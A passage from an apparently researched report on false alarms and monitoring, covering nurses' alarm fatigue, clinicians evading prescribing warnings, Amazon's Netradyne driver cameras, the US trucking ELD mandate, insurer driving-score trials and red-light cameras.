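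How many alarms count as false depends heavily on the definition. Fernandes and colleagues describe a study by Lawless in which the staff of a children's intensive care unit classified 2,176 alarms over a week and judged 68% of them to be false. Another 26% came from the staff's own handling of patients and equipment, and only 5% led to a change in treatment. One could report that 68% of that week's alarms were false or that about 94% were unimportant.

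Authors do not always distinguish false alarms from alarms that are not clinically significant. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports 1,216 alarms in 200 hours of observation, of which 66.3% were false, and compares this with figures from 44.8% to 93.6% in other studies. The highest figure appears to include every alarm that was not clinically significant. Rates also vary by type of ward. According to *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, more than 90% of alarms in children's intensive care and more than 70% in adult intensive care have no relevance to the patient's safety.

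Some alarms signal a problem with the equipment rather than the patient. In *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, 71.5% of the 6,571 alarms in the monitors' logs were technical, most often because a lead or an oxygen probe had come off. These alarms are correct, and someone should reattach the lead or probe, but a nurse who hears dozens of them learns little about which patients are ill.

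Many other alarms end before anyone could reach the bed. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less. A nurse there who waits half a minute before getting up will see most alarms stop by themselves.

### How quickly do nurses respond?

The best evidence comes from observing nurses at work. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) describes a study by Amanda Schondelmeyer and colleagues in which nurses on a general children's ward did not respond to 67% of monitor alarms, often because they saw no need for further assessment or treatment. The researchers note that in some studies of such wards, as few as 1% of alarms were clinically important.

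If nurses matched their responses to a figure like that, they would answer about one alarm in a hundred, but these nurses answered about one in three. Fernandes and colleagues cite a nursing article for the claim that staff who believe 10% of alarms are real will answer about 10%, but these nurses do not seem to follow that rule. The condition at the start of this section suggests why. With q at 1%, answering is still worthwhile if ignoring a real alarm would be more than 99 times as bad as a wasted trip, and on a children's ward it may well be. The students in the chemical plant, by contrast, lost two points whether they ignored a real alarm or answered a false one.

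*Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017) draws on 551 hours of video of 100 children and the 38 nurses who looked after them. The recordings contained 11,745 alarms. Only 50 of these (0.4%) required action, according to a summary in Becker's Hospital Review, and the median response time was 10.4 minutes after statistical adjustment. The response-time analysis covered alarms that sounded while the nurse was out of the room, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where the researchers made the recordings.

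When more than 99% of the alarms need no action, a typical ten-minute response does no harm, but nurses need to answer the others quickly. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that the response time was 1.2 minutes when the monitor signalled a potentially lethal heart rhythm, against 10.4 minutes for other alarms. Bonafide and colleagues concluded that nurses were probably using rules of thumb to judge which alarms were life-threatening. The nurses also became about 15% slower with each hour of their shift, an effect unrelated to how informative the alarms were.

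Unlike the students in the experiments, a nurse can tell alarms apart, so a pattern in the false ones is useful. If nearly all the brief oxygen alarms are false and most heart-rhythm alarms are real, a nurse can safely ignore more alarms than if the same number of false ones occurred at random. Predictable errors can therefore improve a responder's decisions, even though they give a monitored driver a reason to avoid the trigger rather than the hazard.

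### Silencing and switching off

Nurses can also act on the monitor itself, though much of the evidence on this is self-reported. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found that questionnaires were the most common way of measuring alarm fatigue. Only six studies observed behaviour or took direct measurements, and two used laboratory experiments. The publications had no shared definition of alarm fatigue. Michels and colleagues propose one that combines sensory overload and emotional strain with reduced responsiveness to alarms, so a nurse who is exhausted by the noise could score high on a questionnaire while still responding to the alarms.

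Their review lists silencing and disabling alarms among the common reactions and cites a finding that more than half of nurses do one or the other. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

Monitor logs, which record what staff did, give smaller numbers than the questionnaires. Staff on the gynaecological ward silenced or acknowledged 18.8% of alarms. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, staff silenced 33% of the lower-priority oxygen alarms, and the rest stopped without anyone touching the monitor. The two sources are consistent because the logs count alarms and the questionnaires count nurses. Nearly every nurse could sometimes silence alarms even if most alarms were never silenced. Silencing an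 alarm may also be proper if the nurse has already looked at the patient.

Widening the limits, so that a patient's oxygen level must fall further before the monitor sounds, is harder to detect. On the gynaecological ward, the limits differed from the preset values in only 1.9% of the alarms about patients' vital signs. This suggests that staff rarely changed the limits, but the figure may be an underestimate because a monitor with wider limits sounds less often and so adds fewer alarms to the log.

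Some nurses may switch off an alarm because they don't know how to adjust it. Sowan, Staggers and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, asked 30 intensive care nurses to carry out 40 routine tasks on the kind of monitor they used at work. Twenty-eight could turn off a blood-pressure alarm, and 27 could adjust ordinary blood-pressure limits to suit the patient. But only 15 could change the lower limit for mean blood pressure, and only 15 could find the cause of a false heart-rhythm alarm.

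The consequences can be fatal. Bråberg and colleagues describe a patient who died of breathing problems after an operation because staff had turned off the alarms and not turned them back on. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, recorded 98 alarm-related injuries, 80 of them fatal, between January 2009 and June 2012 (cited in Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care*). Reports like these show that harm occurs but not how often, and they cannot separate the effect of false alarms from that of understaffing or poor equipment.

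### When the responder also sets off the alarm

Ignoring an alarm is different from learning to avoid setting it off. A patient's heartbeat or a loose sensor triggers most of the alarms nurses ignore, and those monitors don't track the nurse's own conduct. The evidence on alarm fatigue therefore cannot show whether false alarms teach people to avoid the trigger, however strong the cry-wolf effect is.

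But nurses do cause some alarms. Besides the quarter that Lawless attributed to staff, *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* reports that nurses were in the room for 35% of critical alarms in a newborn unit, and suggests that their care probably set off many of them. One of the remedies Fernandes and colleagues list is to suspend alarms briefly before moving a patient. This avoids the trigger without hiding much of the hazard, as long as the nurse is watching the patient and the alarms come back on afterwards.

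Zhu and colleagues interviewed 27 intensive care nurses in southwest China, who described both safe and dangerous ways to prevent alarms. One nurse prepared each infusion in advance and replaced the old one just before it ran out, so the pump never sounded. Another had seen colleagues turn off blood-pressure monitoring, which meant the machine would stay silent even if the pressure fell to 20. Both practices reduce noise, but changing the infusion early also prevents the interruption in treatment that the pump's alarm warns of. Turning off the monitor leaves a collapse in blood pressure just as likely and makes it harder to notice. A third nurse described rushing to prepare a new infusion after a pump alarm at night and sometimes skipping steps. These are individual accounts, so they don't show how common each practice is.

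The nurses wanted to escape the noise and interruption, since nobody was scoring them on the number of alarms. Doctors who prescribe through a computer are closer to the van driver's position. The software checks each order against the patient's record and warns the doctor if, for instance, two drugs interact or a dose looks too high. The doctor's own order triggers the warning, and the doctor then has to decide what to do about it.

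The doctor can change the treatment, override the warning, or reword the order so that the software no longer detects the problem, for example by splitting a large dose into two smaller orders or typing the drug's name into a comment box. Rewording the order doesn't change the drug the patient gets. If the warning was wrong, the only harm is a less accurate record, but if it was right, the patient is still given a dangerous drug.

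The usual measure of doctors' reactions is the *override rate*, the fraction of warnings that they dismiss. Like the fraction of alarms that nurses leave unanswered, it has the weakness that dismissing an irrelevant warning is correct. It also misses rewording completely, because an order that triggers no warning gives the doctor nothing to override. Widespread rewording would therefore reduce the number of warnings and could be mistaken for safer prescribing. To detect rewording, a researcher would have to find orders that doctors withdrew after a warning and re-entered in another form, and compare them with what the patient received.

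Doctors are more tempted to reword an order when overriding the warning takes more effort. Rewording is more work than dismissing a warning with one click. But if the hospital requires a written justification or a call to the pharmacist for each override, a doctor who expects most warnings to be wrong has a reason to learn which wording avoids them.

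## Do drivers watched by cameras drive more safely or only look safer to the camera?

Amazon's delivery drivers have more reason than nurses to avoid setting off alarms, because the alarms count against them. Claims Journal (2021) reported in February that Amazon had begun installing cameras in its branded vans and said they would give drivers real-time alerts to help them stay safe. The cameras, made by Netradyne, each have one lens facing the road, one facing the driver and two facing the sides. They check for 16 kinds of violation, including speeding, hard braking and distraction, according to *Amazon driver breaks down the A.I. system watching workers for safety violations* (Royle, 2023).

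Amazon still uses the system. A former driver for an Amazon contractor writes in Jacobin's *Amazon Is Perfecting Total Surveillance of Its Workforce* (2026) that most of the company's vehicles now have it, and that each video goes to Amazon, the contractor and the driver. *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell’s “1984” Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans* (Rosenblum, 2026) gives the number of US delivery drivers as about 250,000. Both are opinion pieces hostile to the cameras, but their descriptions of the system match earlier news reports.

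### From a flag to a lost bonus

An internal Amazon document that Vice obtained in 2021 defines several of the triggers. The camera records a following-distance event when the gap to the vehicle ahead is 0.6 seconds or less, which is about 8 metres at 30 miles an hour. It records a distraction when the driver looks down, looks at a phone or talks on one. It also records an event when the driver passes a stop sign without fully stopping, and running a red light counts as ten stop-sign violations.

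Small contracting companies employ Amazon's delivery drivers. Each week Amazon rates every driver on a scale from "poor" to "fantastic" and combines the ratings into a scorecard for the contractor. Safety and compliance make up 40% of the scorecard. One contractor told Vice that a "fantastic" score earned an extra 15 cents a package, or $3,000 in a week with 20,000 packages. The top rating required fewer than five distraction events per 100 routes.

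A contractor with 20 drivers, each working five days a week, covers 100 routes a week. Five false distraction flags would lose it the top rating even if nobody had driven badly. The imaginary van camera described earlier, which wrongly flags one harmless trip in twenty, would produce that many in a typical week.

The contractor decides how much of the loss to pass on. In messages a driver posted on Reddit, one contractor told staff that a single event would cost them their whole incentive. According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon’s AI cameras in delivery vehicles have some drivers crying foul*, Amazon said that base pay never changes and that contractors choose whether to reward safe driving. The penalty F in the basic condition can therefore differ widely between drivers with the same camera and flags.

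### Mirrors, cut-offs and stop signs

Vice's 2021 report relied mainly on interviews with six drivers and the owner of a contracting company. The Alabama driver's complaint about mirror checks describes a mistake even by Amazon's own definition, because looking in the side mirror is neither looking down nor using a phone.

A driver in Los Angeles complained that whenever they prepared to turn right, another car would move into the gap and the camera would announce "maintain safe distance". The camera may have measured the distance correctly, but the other motorist had caused the short gap. The driver could predict the flag but had no obvious way to prevent it, because leaving more room makes it easier for the next car to cut in. A predictable false alarm encourages trigger avoidance only if the driver can prevent the alarm.

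For a driver in Oklahoma, the biggest problem was false stop-sign violations. Vice's report describes three kinds. The camera flagged drivers who stopped beyond the sign because a bush or tree blocked their view, it mistook yield signs for stop signs, and it sometimes reported a stop sign on a dirt road that had none. A driver can avoid the first kind by making an extra stop at the sign. The other two are harder to avoid because the driver has to learn where they happen and stop there even when no stop is needed.

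Other drivers have since made similar complaints. Royle reports that Amber Girts, who described the cameras in a TikTok video, said a colleague had received a phone violation for scratching his beard.

These accounts show that the drivers found such flags unfair, but not how often the flags occurred. Nobody counted the mirror checks that set off no alarm, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter. Several drivers also asked Vice to withhold their names because they feared retaliation, so outsiders cannot easily check what they said.

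The bonus rules give a rough idea of how few false alarms it takes to lose the top rating. Suppose a driver checks the mirrors 200 times on a route. A contractor with the top rating has at most four distraction events in 100 routes, or 20,000 mirror checks, so the camera can have flagged no more than one check in 5,000. If it flagged one in 4,000, the contractor would lose the rating. At contractors with the top rating, then, either the camera very rarely flags mirror checks or the drivers have changed how they check.

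### What do these cameras detect?

*AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing* (Camden, Soccolich and colleagues, 2023), a study from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, measured how often three other brands of camera respond to unsafe driving. The researchers installed cameras from Motive, Samsara and Lytx in one truck on a closed track. A single driver performed six unsafe acts about 39 times each, in daylight, at twilight and at night. The table gives the share of runs in which each camera warned the driver.

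| Unsafe act | Motive | Samsara | Lytx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 95% | 38% | 28% |
| Texting with the phone raised | 92% | 47% | 18% |
| Texting with the phone in the lap | 53% | 15% | 8% |
| Following too closely | 67% | 18% | 28% |
| Rolling through a stop sign | 77% | 0% | Alert switched off |
| No seatbelt | 100% | Alert not enabled | 100% |

All three cameras gave fewer warnings when the driver texted with the phone in the lap. These figures are a rare measurement of h′, the hit rate that remains after someone avoids the trigger. With the Motive camera and the earlier imaginary penalty of 50 per flag, lowering the phone would cut a texting driver's expected loss from 46 to 26.5, but it would probably take the driver's eyes further from the road.

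Whether a camera gave a warning also depended on the lighting and the alert's settings. The Lytx camera warned the driver for 73% of phone calls in daylight but none at night or twilight. Motive's stop-sign alert fires only if the truck doesn't slow below 6 miles an hour, so a driver who rolled past the sign at 5 would not trigger it.

Motive paid for the test and chose the six acts. It then advertised that its camera succeeded 86% of the time and Samsara's 21%. The 21% matches an average across all six tests, including a zero for Samsara's seatbelt alert, which was not properly enabled. Without that test, the average would be about 26%. FreightWaves' *Samsara awarded $30M over Motive’s marketing claims; Motive beats patent infringement case* reports that Samsara received $30.3 million in 2026 in an arbitration that included a dispute over this advertising. The decision is sealed, but Motive's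 *AI Dashcam* product page now carries a notice that the arbitrator ruled the company's claims of being three to four times better "literally false". The dispute is a reason to distrust comparisons between brands, but not the finding that each camera did worse when the phone was in the driver's lap.

The test provides little information about false alarms. Researchers noted them but did not count them against a camera as long as it also gave the correct warning, and they did not assess false alarms in depth. Every scored run involved unsafe driving, so the results cannot be used to calculate a false-alarm rate. A camera that gave every possible warning all the time would have scored 100%. Virginia Tech later tested a camera from Nauto, and Fleet Maintenance's *Nauto edges AI dash cam competitors in VTTI benchmark study* (2025) reports a 100% success rate with an average delay of 3.8 seconds,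 but these figures also measure only correct warnings.

Camden and colleagues report that Lytx had switched off its rolling-stop alert for all customers because it produced too many false alarms. Their test did not include Netradyne's camera, but Lytx's problem makes the Amazon drivers' complaints about stop signs more plausible. Switching off the alert spared careful drivers the false alarms, but it also meant that Lytx's system no longer alerted drivers who really did roll through stop signs.

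### How drivers responded

Some changes in behaviour reduce both the flags and the hazard. Girts said she pulls over to drink coffee because the camera flags drinking at the wheel as distraction. Drinking coffee while driving is legal, and Girts resented the rule, but following it keeps both of a driver's hands free. She also said "we have to remember it's just for safety".

The clearest case of trigger avoidance is the double stop. Several drivers told Vice that they now stop once before the stop sign to satisfy the camera, and again where they can see the crossing traffic. They can still check for traffic at the second stop, so what they mainly lose is time, and drivers with large delivery quotas have little to spare. Mila Rostain, a Harvard law student writing for the labour site OnLabor, argues that repeated stops are particularly dangerous at four-way junctions. That is plausible, since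 another motorist may take the first stop as a signal to go, but Rostain gives no crash figures.

Two other reactions have weaker support. Jackson, in *Amazon's AI-Powered Cameras Punish Its Delivery Drivers*, states that some workers wore sunglasses to stop the camera from reading their eye movements as distraction, but quotes no driver who did so. Rostain, a commentator, writes that some drivers avoid checking their blind spots because the technology tracks their eyes, but also quotes nobody. The Alabama driver told Vice about being flagged for mirror checks but didn't report giving up the checks. Skipping these checks would be the most dangerous response to false alarms, but the evidence that Amazon drivers do it is Rostain's unsupported statement.

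In Overdrive's *‘Tired truckers’ back in the headlines*, the truck driver Gary Buchs gives a better first-hand account of a dangerous reaction, though to a different kind of monitor. The system reported hard braking to the company whose freight he carried. After Buchs braked sharply for a turning car while driving 28 miles an hour in a 35 zone, someone from the company called to ask what he had done. A week later, a traffic light turned yellow as he approached. He hesitated because he was worried about registering another hard brake, and ran the red light.

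Buchs then asked the company to turn the feature off. He didn't mention any lost pay, so a single flag for correct driving and an awkward phone call seem to have been enough. The trigger was the action that prevents a crash in an emergency. This is one person's recollection, but he gave his name and was admitting to a mistake.

Other drivers disabled the monitoring. A driver in Kentucky told Vice that most of the drivers at one company covered the cameras with stickers, and that managers who had dismissed complaints about false alarms now followed a "don't ask, don't tell" policy. Vice had also reported that some contractors encouraged drivers to turn off Mentor, a phone app that scored their driving, to meet delivery quotas. Contractors are supposed to enforce the monitoring, but they lose bonus money when the camera flags a driver, so they benefit from fewer flags whether drivers are driving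 more safely or covering the lens.

### What trucking managers say

*Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior?* (Hazarika, Scott and colleagues, 2026) describes a study based on interviews with 25 managers and follow-up with drivers. The study covered cameras and other monitoring, as well as technology that can take over part of the driving, such as automatic braking. It found two ways such technology can make driving less safe.

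One is avoidance. Supply Chain Now's *When Safety Technologies Backfire and How Managers Can Prevent It*, a summary produced with the journal that published the study, describes drivers who ignored or disabled alerts, covered cameras that faced them, or overrode automatic features. Frequent warnings and false alarms frustrated them, and experienced drivers in particular could feel that their judgement was being questioned. These drivers were mostly rejecting the monitor rather than avoiding its triggers. Interviews with managers may be a poor way to find trigger avoidance, because a manager can see a covered lens but can't see that a driver skipped a mirror check to avoid an alert.

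Some drivers also relied too much on the technology. They expected the truck to correct their mistakes, so they paid less attention and reacted more slowly to surprises. False alarms probably didn't cause this, since people tend to rely on a system that usually works. Making the technology more accurate could therefore reduce avoidance but increase overreliance.

The managers who reported better results asked the driver to describe an event, compared the description with a short clip of it, and discussed what the driver could have done differently. They also explained the purpose of the technology before any problem arose, for example by describing how location data had helped medical staff reach a driver quickly. They admitted when a warning was wrong, which made drivers more willing to listen when one was right.

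Admitting that a flag was wrong may restore trust, but it reduces the penalty for careful driving only if the manager also stops the flag from counting against the driver. Amazon's contractors cannot do this alone, because Amazon calculates the scorecard. They can appeal, and Amazon said its staff review every appealed event, but the contractor who spoke to Vice found the process futile.

The patterns the study identifies are plausible, but a sample of 25 managers is too small to show how common they are. The account of what works also comes largely from managers describing their own methods. Testing it would require comparing crashes in similar fleets with and without this kind of coaching.

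### Did the cameras reduce accidents?

Amazon replied to Vice's report that since it had introduced the cameras, accidents had fallen by 48%, stop-sign and signal violations by 77%, distracted driving by 75%, driving without a seatbelt by 60%, and following-distance problems by 50%. By then more than half of its US fleet had the cameras. In 2023 the company told Royle that the collision rate across its network had fallen by 35%. This smaller figure may cover more vans or a longer period, or use a different definition of a collision, so it does not necessarily mean that the benefit had faded.

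The accident figure deserves the most weight. The other four probably come from the cameras, so double stops and stickers would lower them too.

Better software would also reduce the number of alarms. In the earlier example of 10,000 van trips, 495 of the 585 alarms were false. An update that removed nine in ten of those false alarms would leave about 140 alarms, even if nobody drove differently. That 76% fall is almost exactly what Amazon reported for stop signs. It is unknown whether Netradyne's updates had such an effect, but the percentages alone cannot rule it out.

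Unless Amazon had another source, it must have measured the fall in flags against earlier weeks under the cameras, because a camera cannot count violations before it is installed. Contractors had four weeks of practice before the results affected their scores. If those weeks were the baseline, the fall began when money was first at stake, which gave drivers a reason both to drive better and to learn what the camera reacted to.

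Even the fall in accidents may have other causes. Amazon called the cameras "one of the safety improvements" it had made that year, so it had made others. Traffic and the number of deliveries also change over a year. Without the number of crashes or miles driven, readers can't tell from a percentage whether the fall could be due to chance. If Amazon started with depots that had just had an unusually bad period, their accidents would probably have fallen anyway.

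Amazon would need to compare accidents per mile in vans with and without cameras over the same months to show that the cameras reduced accidents. It was well placed to do this because it introduced the cameras to groups of contractors at different times. Suppose accidents fell from 10 to 5.2 per million miles in vans with cameras, the 48% drop that Amazon reported, and from 10 to 7 in vans still waiting for them. Without cameras, the first group would presumably have fallen to 7 as well, so the cameras would account for only the drop from 7 to 5.2, or about 26%. Choosing the order of the groups at random would make this comparison much more convincing.

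Total crashes could fall even if drivers were avoiding the trigger, as long as the cameras prevented more crashes than they caused. Separate figures for each type of crash would help detect this. If drivers had put their phones away but stopped checking their mirrors, rear-end collisions should have fallen more than collisions during lane changes.

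## Do accidents fall when monitored scores improve?

Amazon published its accident figures without a comparison group. US trucking records include one, because a federal rule required some drivers to start using a monitor that others had already had for years. The records cover both violations and crashes.

From 18 December 2017, nearly all US truck drivers had to record their working hours with an electronic logging device instead of a paper logbook. Limits on working hours are meant to prevent crashes by tired drivers, but paper logs are easy to falsify. In 2015 the Department of Transportation forecast that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to a University of Arkansas summary of research on the mandate.

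### What happened when truckers got electronic logbooks

*Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) used federal crash records and millions of roadside inspections from January 2017 to September 2018. Its comparison group was eight large carriers that had installed the devices long before the mandate.

Electronic logging devices (ELDs) reduced violations of the driving-hours rules, as intended. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers' own account in MH&L News, gives figures for independent owner-operators, most of whom have a single truck. Before the mandate, 10.6% of their inspections found an intentional violation, such as a false log or too many hours at the wheel. This fell to 8.0% when the rule took effect, and to 6.0% after strict enforcement began in April 2018.

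Other kinds of violation went up. The table compares weekly averages in roughly the first eight months of 2017 and of 2018.

| Type of carrier | Unsafe-driving violations | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Owner-operators | +43.4% | +11.6% |
| Two to six trucks | +18.6% | Roughly the same pattern |
| Large carriers | +6.5% | Slight fall, not statistically significant |

The researchers' explanation is that most of these drivers earn more by delivering more. A driver who used to cover 660 miles in 12 hours, at an average of 55 miles an hour, has to average 60 to do it in 11. Balthrop says in *ELD Mandate* (Lockridge, 2022) that a driver whose device shows 20 minutes left has every incentive to rush. Criminologists call this *offence displacement*, a shift from an offence that the authorities watch closely to one that they don't.

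The percentages in the table are raw changes. The full analysis, which adjusted for freight volumes and the numbers of registered carriers and inspections, estimated that unsafe-driving violations at single-truck carriers rose 26%. It also found that small carriers' crashes had not fallen relative to large carriers' and may have risen. The evidence that drivers took more risks is therefore stronger than the evidence that they crashed more.

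The benefit that the government expected would also have been hard to detect. Overdrive's *New truck crash stats show safety improved* reports that 548,521 large trucks were in police-reported crashes in 2024. The forecast of 1,844 fewer crashes is about one for every 300 of those trucks. Federal records cover only the more serious crashes, so the expected fall would be a larger percentage of those, but ordinary variation from year to year could still hide it. The forecast could therefore be right even if researchers found no fall in crashes. But a rise of 11.6%, if the mandate caused it, would far outweigh the expected benefit.

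### Did speeding really increase?

Steve Bryan, chief executive of the data firm Vigillo, told the trade publication CCJ that speeding violations had fallen dramatically across the industry. He compared the eight months before strict enforcement began with the eight months after. He did not dispute the findings on crashes.

Both results could be correct. Bryan looked only at speeding, but across the whole industry, including the large carriers. Scott and colleagues' category of unsafe driving also includes following too closely and frequent lane changes. Bryan compared August to March with April to November, so the weather may account for some of the difference. Scott and colleagues compared the same months in two years. More than three months of Bryan's "before" period also fell after the mandate had begun.

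Bryan thought drivers had slowed down because carriers often bought the logging devices as part of a larger system that reports a truck's speed to the office. Owner-operators usually have no office to report to. If Bryan is right, drivers slowed down where someone was watching their speed, which fits the theory of offence displacement quite well.

Citations are also an imperfect measure because their number depends on how much time officers have. According to FreightWaves' *DOT*, a Department of Transportation report to Congress said that electronic logs were quicker to check and freed officers for other enforcement. Some of the extra unsafe-driving violations might therefore come from more policing rather than worse driving, though more policing could not explain a rise in crashes.

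The department also told Congress that it could not isolate the mandate's effect on safety because of new rules on working hours in September 2020, pandemic exemptions, and a national database of drivers' drug and alcohol violations. These came after the study's data ended, so they don't undermine its results, but they make later national totals a poor test of the mandate. For example, deaths in crashes involving large trucks fell from 5,959 in 2022 to 5,340 in 2024, while the mandate was in force throughout.

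The freight market raises a more serious doubt. If 2018 was a good year for small carriers, they may have had more reason to hurry than large ones, and a national index of freight spending would not fully reflect that difference.

Other critics said the study should have counted crashes caused by fatigue, since the mandate was meant to prevent those. Balthrop replied that fatigue crashes are difficult to measure. Which crashes to count also depends on whether the question is about fatigue or overall safety. If the devices prevented 100 crashes by tired drivers and caused 100 by hurried ones, they would have reduced fatigue crashes without making the roads safer.

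### The logbook is accurate, but it only measures hours

A logging device records how long a driver has been working, which is exactly what the rule limits. A driver who keeps to the limit should seldom be wrongly flagged, so *f* in the basic condition is close to zero.

When a device flags a well-rested driver for running ten minutes over the limit to reach a safe parking place, the flag is arguably a false alarm. But the fault is in the rule, not the device, and the same rule applied when logs were kept on paper. Falsifying a paper log was the simplest kind of trigger avoidance. The new devices made that harder, so drivers reduced their hours and apparently drove faster to make up the time.

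The rushing is therefore hard to blame on unfair flags. It is closer to the multitask problem, in which people neglect whatever the employer cannot measure. Long hours at the wheel and speed both cause crashes, but the mandate tightened monitoring of only the hours, and reducing false alarms would not change that. The University of Arkansas summary describes the link between fatigue and fatal truck crashes as fairly limited, and the link with unsafe driving as much stronger.

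### A randomised trial of driving scores

Many US car insurers offer a discount to customers who let a phone app or in-car device score their driving. To test whether this makes people drive better, Ebert, McDonald and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania randomly divided 1,449 drivers into four groups (*A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving*, 2025). They did the work for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a charity that motoring clubs support.

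An app recorded everyone's driving for six weeks before the researchers intervened. For the next 12 weeks, the control group received no feedback. The second group received weekly text messages with scores for speeding, hard braking, rapid acceleration and handheld phone use. The third had to focus on one low-scoring behaviour at a time, with a weekly target, and the fourth chose its own behaviour and target. Drivers in the three feedback groups could earn up to $100 for a good overall score. The app then recorded for six more weeks, without feedback or bonuses.

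| Measure | Control group | Feedback groups |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding, minutes per hour | 2.3 | 2.0–2.1 |
| Hard brakes per 100 miles | 9.7 | 7.7–8.2 |
| Rapid accelerations per 100 miles | 11.5 | 8.6–9.7 |
| Handheld phone use, minutes per hour | 3.6 | 3.6–3.8 |
| Drivers who reported a crash | 5.2% | 4.8%–5.9% |

Compared with the control group, drivers who received feedback sped 11% to 13% less, braked hard 16% to 21% less, and accelerated rapidly 16% to 25% less. The control group also knew that the app was recording them, so these differences come from the feedback and the money, not from being watched. The three kinds of feedback worked about equally well.

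Phone use did not improve, because the scoring made it look like the drivers' smallest problem. Before the feedback began, they averaged 92.5 out of 100 for phone use, although they were handling their phones for about 6% of their driving time, and only 67 for acceleration. Penn Medicine's *Safe driving habits boosted by insurance plans* (2026), which announced the journal version of the study, quotes Ebert as saying that the average driver got an "A" for phone use and deserved a "C". Drivers worked on what the app marked down, whether or not it was the most dangerous thing they did, and only about a quarter said they had tried to improve their phone use.

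Crashes were not one of the trial's planned outcomes. The last row of the table comes from a survey at the end of the 12 weeks, in which 72 drivers reported a crash over the previous 18 weeks. The first six of those weeks were before any feedback. The trial was also far too small to detect a modest benefit. It had about 360 drivers in each group, and would have needed roughly 27,000 in each for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5.2% to 4.7% in the share reporting a crash.

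Penn Medicine also reports Ebert's estimate that the United States could have 300,000 fewer crashes a year if everyone joined such a programme. This is a projection, and any projection from these scores has to assume that hard braking still predicts crash risk as well after drivers start trying to reduce it. Drivers who brake hard do crash more often, partly because hard braking is a sign of tailgating. Leaving a bigger gap should reduce both the braking and the risk, but if drivers simply brake less while following just as closely, their scores improve and the danger remains.

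Two details suggest that most of the improvement was real. Overall scores stayed higher during the last six weeks, when drivers were not paid for them, and drivers who had only been managing their scores would have had no reason to continue. Drivers also had little money to gain from managing their scores, since the feedback groups earned on average $2.67 more than the control group's scores would have earned. An insurance customer with a large discount at stake, or a delivery driver who might lose a bonus, has more to gain from finding a trick.

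### Does a penalty for hard braking make people brake too little?

The trial counted a hard brake whenever a car slowed at 0.30 g or more, about 6.6 miles an hour per second. A tester for Consumer Reports' *What You're Giving Up When You Let Your Car Insurer Track You* braked at that rate on a test track and described it as a typical stop at a sign or a red light. Even braking at 11 miles an hour per second fell far short of an emergency stop. Six of the ten largest insurers told the magazine that their hard-braking thresholds were between 6 and 10 miles an hour per second.

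If the tester is right, many of the recorded events are false alarms that drivers can easily learn to predict. Consumer Reports warned that drivers might roll through stop signs to protect their discount, or speed up when a light turns yellow. Gary Buchs, the truck driver who ran a red light after a call about hard braking, described a similar temptation. A spokesman for the insurer Nationwide disagreed, arguing that the rule requires people to pay attention and leave more distance. Insurers also told the magazine that one or two hard stops make little difference to a discount, which gives drivers less reason to avoid any particular one.

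No study appears to have measured how often drivers respond as Consumer Reports feared. In the Pennsylvania trial, speeding and rapid acceleration both fell. This is weak evidence that drivers did not start regularly racing through yellow lights, which would probably have increased one or the other. The trial provides no similar evidence about stop signs, because a driver who rolls through one at 10 miles an hour brakes less and then accelerates less, which would raise two of the four scores without lowering the others.

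The researchers seem to have foreseen the problem, because one of their text messages told drivers to slam on the brakes if necessary to prevent a crash. Observing drivers at a few junctions, or checking the speeds their phones recorded at known stop signs, could show whether drivers with a braking score stop less often than those without one.

### Insurance claims give a better measure of harm

Unlike the trial, *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) used accident records that did not come from the monitor. The data came from a large US insurer and covered more than a million customers between 2012 and 2016. New customers could plug a device into their car for up to six months, and the insurer used their mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking to set later premiums.

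Drivers who accepted the monitoring device became 30% safer while it was in the car, judging by their claims. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* compares each driver's monitored period with the periods that followed. Safe drivers were more likely to sign up, but this alone can't explain the result because each driver is compared with themselves. Jin and Vasserman also used customers without the device to account for changes that affected everyone.

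If many customers had only learned to raise their scores without driving more safely, for instance by rolling through stop signs, their claims should not have fallen so far. This is the best evidence in the section that rewarding a driving score can reduce harm. However, the customers had volunteered, and people who expect to drive more carefully for a few months may be the most likely to do so. Drivers might respond differently if an employer imposed cameras on all of them.

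Some of the fall may also have come from people driving less, since the device counted mileage and the insurer counted claims per six months. Driving fewer miles reduces accidents even if each mile is driven no more safely.

The rise in claims after monitoring ended seems to conflict with the lasting improvement in the Pennsylvania trial. Both findings could be true, because the trial measured scores rather than claims and followed drivers for only six weeks afterwards. The habits that lasted may also have been the ones that mattered least for crashes.

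### Red-light cameras replaced one kind of crash with another

Researchers studying red-light cameras need to count each type of crash separately. A car that runs a red light may hit crossing traffic (an angle crash), while a car that stops suddenly may be hit from behind.

Gallagher and Fisher (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence when there are Offsetting Risks*, describe drivers as comparing the expected cost of continuing with that of stopping. Suppose a driver near a junction thinks that braking hard adds a crash risk worth $20. If the chance of a $100 fine is 1%, the fine adds only $1 to the expected cost of continuing. If a camera makes the fine nearly certain, the fine adds almost $100, so even without any false alarms, the driver may brake when continuing would have been safer.

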